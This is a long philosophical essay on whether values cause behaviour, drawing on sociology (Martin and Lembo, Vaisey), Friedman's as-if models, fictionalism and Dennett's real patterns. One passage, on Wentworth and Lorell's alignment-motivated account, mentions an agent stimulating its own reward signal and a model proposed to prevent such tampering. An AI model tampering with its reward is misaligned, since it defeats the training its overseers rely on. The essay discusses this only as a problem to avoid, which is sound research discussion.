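The second step of the argument is too strong as a general claim. Professed values predict some behaviour poorly, including helpfulness and honesty, but people's scores for tradition predict fairly well how religious they are. People can also fall short of a standard they hold. If nobody could value honesty and still lie, Maya would have no reason to be ashamed of her expense claim. So a mismatch between values and conduct isn't a paradox, although a theory that explains every mismatch in this way predicts nothing. The landowners are a harder case because they boasted, and people seldom boast about falling short of a standard they accept.

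The third step is right about the definition it addresses, but few people need that definition. A lasting attitude that someone regards as justified is only one possible cause of conduct, and fear of an audit is another. Researchers can also look for the attitude before they look at the conduct. Sharon Arieli's exercises about helping raised students' benevolence scores and made them more willing to volunteer. The exercises could have raised the scores alone, so the hypothesis that values affect behaviour was not true by definition.

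The charge about personality depends on how broadly personality is defined. On standard five-trait questionnaires, traits and values overlap only moderately, and values sometimes predict things that traits don't, such as votes. Martin and Lembo use a broader definition, in which personality includes every stable tendency to respond to situations in a particular way. That definition makes values part of personality, but it also includes abilities such as speaking Welsh. Martin and Lembo can't fairly criticise others for defining values as whatever produces behaviour and then explain the same findings with an equally broad concept.

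Their criticism does show that Schwartz's questionnaires may not measure values in Kluckhohn's sense. A woman who says she is like someone who seeks adventure hasn't said that adventure is worth seeking, or that she would defend seeking it. Her score may reflect something real that affects what she does, but this could be a taste rather than a value.

### Picking oneself out of a line-up

The defenders' best-known evidence comes from Vaisey's *Motivation and justification* (2009), which used a study that questioned the same American teenagers more than once. In interviews, the teenagers couldn't state clear principles for judging right and wrong. But when the survey asked how they would decide what to do if they were unsure what was right, they could choose from a short list: do what made them happy, do what would help them get ahead, follow the advice of an adult they respected, or do what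 God or scripture told them. Their choices strongly predicted their behavior at the time of a later survey.

Vaisey compares this to a police line-up, where a witness who can't describe a face may still recognise it. He proposed a *dual-process* model, in which people have a practical way of thinking that moves them to act and a separate way of talking that they use to justify themselves. Interviews mostly pick up the talking. If he is right, Mills could be correct that people make up their reasons afterwards, even if they had a moral outlook beforehand.

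This weakens the first step of the dilemma, because it describes something between a principle that people profess and a mere name for the cause of their behaviour. Teenagers recognised the outlook when they saw it, before the behaviour it predicted. Martin and Lembo call the findings impressive but think the teenagers were recognising what type of person they are. That seems only partly fair, because "I would do what scripture tells me" says what counts as a good reason, while "I don't smoke cannabis" doesn't. But teenagers who choose scripture also tend to have religious parents and friends, whose supervision may affect their behaviour. Researchers can adjust for some of these influences in a survey, but others may remain because the outlooks weren't assigned at random.

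Andrew Miles added in 2015 that values affect behaviour across many situations because they are tied to people's sense of who they are. He argued that values work through fast thinking as well as deliberation, so a person can act on a principle without consciously thinking of it first.

An outlook that changed every few months would hardly count as a value. In 2020 Kevin Kiley and Vaisey looked at 183 questions that the General Social Survey had asked the same Americans three times. If people revise their views in light of experience, someone who changes her answer between the first and second interviews should mostly keep the new answer in the third, but if people have settled dispositions, she should drift back towards her old one. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions better, and lasting changes were somewhat more common among the young and on prominent public issues.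 Vaisey has also argued in another paper that political opinions change largely because younger generations replace older ones.

Most of those questions were about opinions and habits, not moral outlooks as such. Martin and Lembo would expect settled dispositions if the questions measured personality. Panel surveys can show that something about people lasts, but to show that it is a value, a researcher would also have to ask whether people think it is justified, or observe how they react when they or others go against it.

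### The replies since 2020

Vaisey (2021) continued the argument in *Welcome to the Real World*. He argued that sociologists of culture only pretend to work with other disciplines, using the study of values as his main example, and urged them to do it properly. Martin and Lembo (2022) replied the following spring in *Response to Vaisey*. His complaint has some force against the original article. The most relevant evidence on whether values cause anything comes from experiments that try to change people's values, mostly run by psychologists, and an argument from correlations and definitions can't replace that evidence. But borrowing from psychology doesn't settle whether psychologists' questionnaires measure values, so sociologists would take on that dispute too.

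Other sociologists have tried to change the concept without giving it up. Nathalie Heinich (2020), in *A Pragmatic Redefinition of Value(s)*, builds on John Dewey's idea of valuation to avoid what she sees as flaws in surveys of values and in some studies of value judgements. Louis Quéré (2020), in *How Can the Field of Value Be Made More Pragmatic?*, thinks she should have gone further, and objects that she separates values from ethics. Steinert, in *Sociology and Value*, describes a wider "pragmatist turn". Such researchers study what people do when they judge or compare things. Martin and Lembo accept that this approach avoids the dilemma, but they don't think it explains what moves people to act.

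*Challenging Substantialist Orthodoxies in Value Research*, a study of religiosity, authoritarianism and materialism, makes a more sceptical proposal. It treats values mainly as "cognitive simplifications" rather than imperatives that drive behaviour. On this view, a teenager who says he is "for tradition" is using shorthand for his positions on many issues. The shorthand might predict his behaviour quite well without causing it.

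Sociologists have not generally accepted eliminativism. *Sociology of values or sociology of morality?* (2024) still calls values and morality the key concepts sociologists use for the normative side of social life, and identifies a separate research tradition around each.

### Interests instead

Martin and Lembo want to replace values with interests, which they define as ties between a person and particular objects or people. An interest has three parts. The person's mind is directed at the object, she pays attention to it, and she extends her sense of self to include it, so that what happens to it seems to happen to her. For example, a parent may be more upset by her child's bleeding knee than by her own. Martin and Lembo support this with experiments in which people remembered objects better, and found them more attractive, when they believed the objects were theirs.

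On this account, a person's interests are those she would recognise from her own experience. This excludes "objective" interests, which a researcher attributes to people whether or not they feel them, because nobody can work out what would be best for a person in the long run.

On this account, Myrdal's landowners dealt honestly with their white neighbours because they felt tied to them, and cheated Black people because they felt no such tie. This explains the difference without assuming that the landowners had a general attitude to honesty that affected them only some of the time.

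Martin and Lembo say that nobody has found a gap between the interests people express and what they do. But such gaps seem easy to find. Someone may say she is interested in learning Italian, buy a textbook and never open it. They would reply that people are sometimes not interested in what usually interests them, and that this isn't strange. A defender of values could say the same about a landowner who didn't care about honesty that afternoon. If the unopened textbook instead shows that she never had the interest, then interests are just whatever people act on, and the claim that interests move people is as empty as submergence. Martin and Lembo increase this danger by defining the term so broadly that anything involving the self may generate an interest.

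They can escape this dilemma by relying on the independent signs they describe, such as attention and memory. A researcher could measure whether Italian words draw the woman's attention before finding out whether she studies. But defenders of values can escape in the same way, by looking for shame, or for anger at other people's lies. So interests have only a practical advantage over values, which is that psychologists already have ways to measure attention, and nobody has to decide whether a person's interest in Italian is justified.

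Honesty towards strangers is also hard to explain in terms of interests. In 2019 Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined data from 90 experiments in which people reported something private, such as the roll of a die, and earned more for some reports than for others. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, though most had no particular tie to the experimenter. Abeler and his colleagues think that people want both to be honest and to look honest. Martin and Lembo could count wanting to look honest as an interest in one's own image. But they take interests to be in particular objects, and honesty in general isn't one. If they allow interests in such things, they have reintroduced something very like values under another name.

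### What researchers would do differently

Vaisey used teenagers' hopes for their education, as distinct from what they expected to achieve, as a measure of what they valued. Martin and Lembo accept his main findings but explain them by saying that school is often dull, especially for pupils who do badly and can't see where it leads. A survey designed on their principles would ask pupils which lessons hold their attention and what they think a qualification would get them. If those answers explained the low hopes, a teacher would do better to connect lessons with pupils' lives than to lecture them on the value of education. A school could test this by randomly assigning classes to each approach.

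Housing is a similar case. Black Americans are less likely to own their homes. In interviews, some said they were committed to the American dream of owning a home but knew they would probably have to buy at a high price and sell at a low one, unlike most white buyers. Their lower rate of ownership need not mean that they put less value on saving for the future. A questionnaire on the importance of saving would not have revealed this expectation about prices, whatever they answered.

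An ethnographer would need to change how she uses people's explanations. Martin and Lembo complain that sociologists are too ready to believe articulate people, such as doctors, and too suspicious of people who explain themselves badly. The ethnographer could note who asked for a reason and what was at stake, and compare the answer with what people say when nobody has challenged them. *How Americans Judge*, a study of the standards by which Americans praise and condemn, suggests that these circumstances would matter, because which people judged alike changed when they were judging institutions or finding fault.

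A defender of values could adopt most of these methods, but the two sides would expect different results when someone's ties change. Suppose Maya moves to a new firm in another city, where she knows nobody and doesn't much like her colleagues. If her honesty depended on her ties to particular people, she should become less careful about the truth until she forms new ones. If she values honesty, she should be about as truthful in her first week as in her last at the old firm, including the occasional £40.

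## Values as useful fictions and as real patterns

Someone who only needs to predict how honest Maya will be at the new firm could say that she will behave *as if* she values honesty, without deciding whether she does. Economists have long defended their models this way.

### Billiards and cigarettes

Milton Friedman compared an expert billiards player to someone who does geometry before each shot, though he didn't think the player really does any. In the 1953 passage, which Evonomics quotes, he trusted the comparison because a player who couldn't reach "essentially the same result" in some other way would not be an expert. This reasoning is harder to apply to values, because players who keep missing don't become experts, while people who act inconsistently on their values mostly carry on living as before.

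Friedman thought that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose. He thought asking businessmen how they make decisions was about as good a test as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. He admitted that an as-if model can work for one purpose and fail for another. To predict how a permanent tax would affect the price of cigarettes, he would treat the manufacturers as perfect competitors. But when the government capped prices in the Second World War and costs rose, the manufacturers made many more cigarettes, although perfect competitors would have made fewer. Friedman thought they wanted to keep their market share and the prestige of their brands. So he needed to know something about the firms' real aims to say where the model would fail.

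A critic at Mises Wire objects that, on Friedman's view, the only fault in the phlogiston theory of burning would be that its predictions weren't accurate enough. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, instead reads Friedman as a realist about causes.

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger went further than "as if" requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger* calls him the father of fictionalism. In *The Philosophy of As-If* (1911), he distinguished hypotheses, which scientists hope are true, from fictions, which they know to be false but can't do without. One of his examples was Adam Smith's assumption that people in a market act only from self-interest. Someone who follows Friedman can say that Maya behaves as if she values honesty and have no opinion about her mind. But if her valuing honesty is a fiction in Vaihinger's sense, she doesn't have that value.

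### Speaking loosely and speaking falsely

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims that people often conflate as "fictionalism". The first, about language, is that a colleague who says "Maya values honesty" may not be trying to say anything literally true, just as Romeo isn't making a claim about astronomy when he says that Juliet is the sun. The second, about what exists, is that Maya has no such attitude.

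Either claim could be true without the other. The colleague might mean his remark literally and be wrong, like a chemist who believed in phlogiston. Or he might be speaking loosely about how Maya tends to behave, even though she does have the attitude. Eliminativists also deny that she has it, so that denial alone doesn't make someone a fictionalist.

The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers would test the claim about language by studying how people use such sentences, and the claim about existence by studying Maya. People seem to use the sentences literally, since someone who finds out that Maya has been lying for years will usually say he was wrong about her.

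A fictionalist also has to explain what the colleague communicates if he isn't speaking literally. On one version, someone who says "the number of apples is two" is describing how the apples are arranged, and mentions the number only as a way of doing so. "Maya values honesty" would then mean that her choices and feelings are arranged as they would be if she had a lasting attitude to honesty. The sentence can still be right or wrong about Maya, because her choices and feelings may or may not be arranged that way. This version describes how people already talk, whereas Joyce's moral fictionalism recommends a pretence.

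### Values on a screen

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, developed an account like this for research on AI alignment. They note that people seem to learn what they value, much as they learn other things, and propose that the brain treats its own reward signals as evidence about their values. For example, someone who tries escamoles (ant larvae) for the first time and enjoys them concludes that they are worth eating.

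On this account, a reward makes a creature repeat what it did, and the creature also uses it to update its beliefs about its own values. This second role matters if the creature can stimulate its own reward signal. It would do so all day if it wanted only the signal, but if it treats the signal as evidence, it has no more reason to do that than someone who wants a warm house has to hold a match under the thermometer. Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt had already proposed an idealised form of the model for AI, mainly to prevent this kind of tampering.

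To explain what the beliefs are about, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television showing an unfamiliar object, which they call a squirgle. A computer generated the video, so there is no squirgle outside it. Viewers can still recognise the squirgle from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed. The squirgle is a thing to the extent that the pictures are easier to describe as many views of one object than as unrelated patches of light.

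They treat a person's values in the same way, with reward signals in place of the screen. Her values are whatever consistent valuation accounts for those signals compactly. Suppose her rewards are high around sports cars. If valuing speed and admiration already explains those rewards, there is no need to add that she values sports cars. If it doesn't, adding this makes the description shorter. Her values in this sense differ from what she says she values, what she chooses, and her own best estimate of her values. Wentworth and Lorell say that if no consistent valuation compresses someone's rewards well, a sceptic who doubts that her values exist would be entirely right.

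The comparison with the television gives them a way to separate three things that can look alike:

| On the television | In a person | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| One squirgle appears for an hour, then a different one | Rewards change for good as someone ages or has a child | Her values have changed |
| A viewer notices a feathery patch that the earlier pictures also show | Someone who thought she wanted power finds that she hates trampling on people to get it | Her beliefs about her values have changed |
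| Half the screen turns blue | Someone feels a drug rush | The signal is faulty |

The blue screen is the easiest case, because viewers know that televisions often fail like that and have never seen an object do it. The case of power is harder, because a viewer can replay the earlier pictures to check whether the patch was there, but someone who has never had to trample on anyone has no earlier feelings to check. Wentworth and Lorell say that she may realise on reflection that she would have been squeamish all along. The rule of compression favours "she has always been squeamish" because it is shorter than "she became squeamish last March", but the shorter description could still be false.

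### Salt, drugs and other people

Rats normally dislike very salty water, but a rat that is short of salt enjoys it. A commenter on the post argued that it is misleading to say this rat's values have changed, because it has valued keeping its body in balance the whole time. Wentworth and Lorell's criterion handles this case well, because the rat's values count as unchanged if one valuation that takes account of its need for salt compresses the rewards better than two separate valuations. However, this works only if the description can include the amount of salt in the rat's body. An observer who had only a record of its rewards and drinks would find that its values had changed.

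In an experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013, rats learned that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of extremely salty water, and they kept away from the lever. The experimenters then made the rats salt-deficient, which they had never been before. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before they had tasted the water in their new state. They can't have been relying only on a summary of past rewards.

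Another commenter objected to how Wentworth and Lorell treat drugs. Some people say that a drug hijacks their reward system, and others say that they love it, though the rush may be the same. The commenter thought the difference was in how people feel about the idea of themselves pursuing the drug, which may depend on what their friends think. Wentworth and Lorell's account allows for this, because people's beliefs about the world include beliefs about themselves, so the drug and being a drug-taker can bring different rewards. That fits Maya, who enjoys her four o'clock cigarette but dislikes being a smoker. But it also suggests that two people could have the same rush and disagree about whether the signal is faulty, without either being mistaken. A faulty reward signal would then differ from a broken television, since people's opinions don't affect whether a television is broken.

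The commenter also objected that other people can influence our values, and asked whether we should endorse the resulting changes. A child whose friends prize hard work may come to feel good about dutiful work, when with different parents she might have got the same feeling from solving puzzles. An adult may move house and find, a few years later, that he shares his new neighbours' politics. If their rewards have changed permanently, then by Wentworth and Lorell's criterion their values have too. If someone had persuaded them with bad arguments, they could correct the mistake as they would any other. In the remaining cases, compression can show that their values changed but not whether they improved, which was also the difficulty with Lonnie and his milk.

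One reader imagined losing all her reward signals and getting a device that could program new ones. She might choose to restore her excitement at solving problems and her disgust at eating bugs. Her values would then determine her rewards, not the other way round. The defence of the view that rewards determine values compared this case to a messaging company that rebuilds its lost main database from temporary copies. The database is still normally the authority on what people wrote.

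This is a reasonable answer about ordinary life, but it makes it harder to call values fictional. While the woman is rebuilding her rewards, only the copies guide what she does. These copies are stored beliefs about what is worth wanting, and they outlast the signals. A functionalist would probably say we should have called these stored beliefs her values from the start.

Commenters discussed the account again in 2025 on posts such as *What Is The Alignment Problem?* and *Human Values ≠ Goodness*. In one exchange, a critic suggested asking people in the street for ten everyday cases in which their desires and values conflict, and predicted that the definition would pick out the desire every time. The reply was that desires tend to be short-sighted and values longer-term or deeper. That is often true, but it doesn't deal with an example from another discussion, a sadist who would enjoy hurting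 people all his life but never does it because he thinks it is wrong. Most people would say that his refusal expresses his values. His rewards may include some guilt at the thought of hurting anyone, but the pleasure could be much stronger.

All this assumes that people have a single reward signal. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asks what, if anything, in us corresponds to the reward function in theories of learning. Neuroscientists have found graded signals for things like juice, but it is still a hypothesis that a single signal also covers shame and squeamishness.

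### Dennett's bar code

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used compression to defend the reality of beliefs and desires. He described a program that made pictures of 900 dots. It printed rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, to form five black bars, then changed some of the dots at random. Listing every dot in such a picture takes 900 bits. A shorter description is "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88…". Dennett said that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can think of that description.

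In one of Dennett's pictures, the program had changed so many dots that listing the exceptions would cancel out the saving from describing the dots by their pattern. It was the same program with more noise, but he thought there was something self-contradictory about saying that an indiscernible pattern was there. Suppose Maya has a lasting attitude to honesty, but fear, tiredness and lack of money interfere so often that her conduct looks random. On Dennett's criterion, there is no pattern of honesty in her conduct. A realist about values has to disagree and say that she has the value, but that it is very hard to detect.

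Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. One critic objected that centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions, and another, Fred Dretske, that they were obviously real. Dennett contrasted them with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but can't be used to predict anything. He declined to say whether his view of beliefs was a kind of realism. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion to make Dennett's view a realist one. Under this criterion, a system has a pattern if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern.

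Wentworth and Lorell's criterion is close to Dennett's, although they compress reward signals and he mostly compresses behaviour. They call values fictional because the reward signals don't represent any physical object. Harry Potter is fictional in the same sense, since the ink in the novels and whatever was in J. K. Rowling's brain exist, but the boy they refer to doesn't.

However, a reply in the discussion of their post extends the analogy to the temperature of a gas. Even someone who knew the speed of every particle would be very slightly unsure of the temperature, if temperature is the quantity in the standard equation from which the speeds are drawn. One could therefore treat the particles as portraying a fictional temperature. If values are fictional only in the sense that temperature is, calling them fictional is a useful warning against looking for a separate object in the brain,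 but it is no reason to think that Maya's valuing honesty is less real than the heat of a kettle. The claim would be stronger if "fiction" had Vaihinger's meaning, in which the description is false, but Wentworth and Lorell think that statements about someone's values can be accurate.

### What a value saves

Suppose an observer has recorded 1,000 occasions on which Maya could either speak up or keep quiet, and she did each about equally often. One bit records one yes-or-no answer, so the full list costs 1,000 bits. The observer then tries the rule "she speaks up when silence would mislead someone", which takes 50 bits to state. To recover the record exactly, he also has to say where the rule fails. If it is right in a proportion *p* of cases, this costs on average

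−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits for each choice. The totals are:

| How often the rule is right | Stating the rule | Correcting it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 55% | 50 | 993 | 1,043 |
| 63% | 50 | 951 | 1,001 |
| 90% | 50 | 469 | 519 |

A rule that is right 90 per cent of the time nearly halves the description. One that is right 55 per cent of the time makes the description longer, so by this test it does not describe a value. A 50-bit rule has to be right more than about 63 per cent of the time to shorten the description.

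The weak rule still predicts slightly better than guessing, and with more data it would save more bits than it takes to state. Over 10,000 choices, it would bring the total to about 9,978 bits. Taken strictly, the test implies that Maya lacks the value after 1,000 choices and has it after 10,000, even if nothing about her has changed. Dennett can reply that a record is only part of a much larger body of data, which contained the pattern all along. But for Maya, that larger body must include choices she hasn't made yet, and perhaps some she never will make.

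### Rival rules

Two different rules can shorten a record by the same amount. A 325-bit rule that is right 97 per cent of the time also brings Maya's record to about 519 bits. In Dennett's version, Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich if they allow for their errors when they bet. Dennett saw no need to say that only one of them has found the real pattern.

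Rules that attribute different values to the same person are more troubling. Suppose one observer thinks that Maya values honesty and another thinks she values loyalty. Each has a 50-bit rule that is right 900 times out of 1,000. If the rules are never wrong on the same occasion, they disagree 200 times. Someone who uses both rules can describe her choices in far fewer bits than either observer. Stating both rules takes 100 bits, they are always right when they agree, and settling each disagreement takes one more bit, so the total is about 300 bits. The shortest of these descriptions is therefore that Maya values both honesty and loyalty and might act on either when they conflict.

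But suppose the two rules disagree on only 20 occasions, with each right on half of them. Using both would now take about 554 bits, more than using one. Neither observer can improve his description by borrowing from the other, and the 20 occasions might be the ones that matter most. Dennett imagined two interpretations of a woman called Ella that were about equally successful overall, although only one predicted that she would decide to kill herself. He thought there might be no deeper fact about which interpretation gave her real beliefs, even after that prediction came true.

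That is hard to accept in Ella's case. Dennett conceded that enough detail about her brain and body might have shown beforehand what she would do, but he thought that using this detail meant predicting her behavior at a lower level than that of beliefs and desires. A realist would treat the same detail as evidence of what she wanted.

McAllister raises the problem for science in general. Any data set contains many patterns, and scientists need a way to tell which are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. One answer is to look for the smallest model that predicts as well as the data allow. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a response to Dennett, noted that a technique exists for constructing such models, though nobody had yet proved that each process has only one. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield published a proof in 2001 for processes whose statistics don't change over time. So ties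 like the one between Jones and Brown arise because people accept less than the best possible prediction. This gives limited support to a realist about values, because people change over time and the best model of Maya might not mention honesty or loyalty.

### The price of a word

The rule takes only 50 bits because the observer's language already has a word for misleading people. In a language that could describe only sounds and movements, the same rule might take 600 bits. With 469 bits for corrections, the total would be 1,069, and the value would disappear even though Maya had not changed.

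Mathematicians have partly answered this by proving that changing the language alters the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. The choice of language therefore matters less as the record grows. Over 10,000 choices, for example, using the 600-bit rule would reduce the total to about 5,290 bits. But Maya will have a limited number of opportunities to mislead someone, and the fixed amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages.

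Dennett ruled out naming a whole picture "F" and then claiming to have sent it in a single letter. This saves no bits, because a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names about 900 bits long. The same argument rules out a language in which Maya's entire record is the letter M, but it doesn't settle whether "honest" should be a short word.

People use value words such as "honest" to describe one another, which is one reason to think the length of a word's definition should be divided among all the people it helps to describe. If the same 600-bit definition helps to describe 100 people, it adds six bits per person. A value that many people share is therefore easier to defend than one a psychologist has devised for a single patient, if the objection is that the definition takes more bits than it saves. The defence fails if "honest" refers to different conduct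 in each person, because the observer then needs a new definition for each of them.

### From pattern to cause

A barometer reading also compresses the record of later storms, but it doesn't cause them. Dennett denied that his account left beliefs without causal powers, because he thought that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has already discovered a causal power. His example was a restaurant sign saying "Free Lunch", which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing the sign's meaning will affect the crowd more than changing its colour. The meaning is a good example of a cause, but mainly because someone could change the meaning and the colour separately and count the customers, not just because the prediction succeeds.

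The *interventionist* test of causation is to change one thing and see whether another changes. James Woodward, the philosopher who has developed the test in most detail, sets strict conditions for an intervention. It must take control of the supposed cause, so that the cause's usual influences no longer determine it. It must not affect the outcome except through the supposed cause, and it must not be correlated with anything else that affects the outcome.

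If Maya's value is only the pattern in her 1,000 choices, it can't pass this test, just as a pattern of vegetarian meals can't cause one of the meals that make it up. To pass, the value has to be something that could change before the choices it is supposed to explain.

Wentworth and Lorell think values are involved in decisions, and that people choose what they expect to be best, allowing for uncertainty about their own values. But an experimenter could intervene only on what Maya *believes* she values, or on the rewards those beliefs come from. In the same way, children dress up as wizards because of what they have read about Harry Potter, not because of anything he did. So Maya's stored beliefs could pass the interventionist test, but the fictional values they are about could not.

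A pattern can also come from many separate causes. Dennett produced a second set of black bars by scattering dots more densely in some places than in others, rather than with a program that printed ten dots of each colour in turn. He then repeatedly picked a tiny window at random and changed all the dots in it to the majority colour, which produced fairly sharp edges. Maya might similarly be honest at work because of the receipts, with friends because they would find out, and with strangers because lying is tiring. "She values honesty" would describe her conduct briefly, and Dennett thought it could be rational to use the simplest description and ignore how the pattern arose. That is sensible for someone who only wants to predict what she will do. But her employer, who might pay for a course on the value of honesty, needs to know whether her honesty has a single cause that the course could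 change.

Even if there is, it might matter how the course changes it. In 2004, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed a similar problem with total cholesterol. On the medical view they relied on, one kind of cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it, so the effect of raising a patient's total depends on which kind increases. "How much Maya values honesty" could be a total of this kind. Two courses might raise her score by the same amount, but one that made her proud of being truthful might reduce her false claims, while one that made her ashamed of past lies might lead her to hide them with new ones. If different ways of strengthening the value had much the same effect on what she claims, and on what she tells her friends, researchers could treat it as a cause without knowing how her brain produces it.
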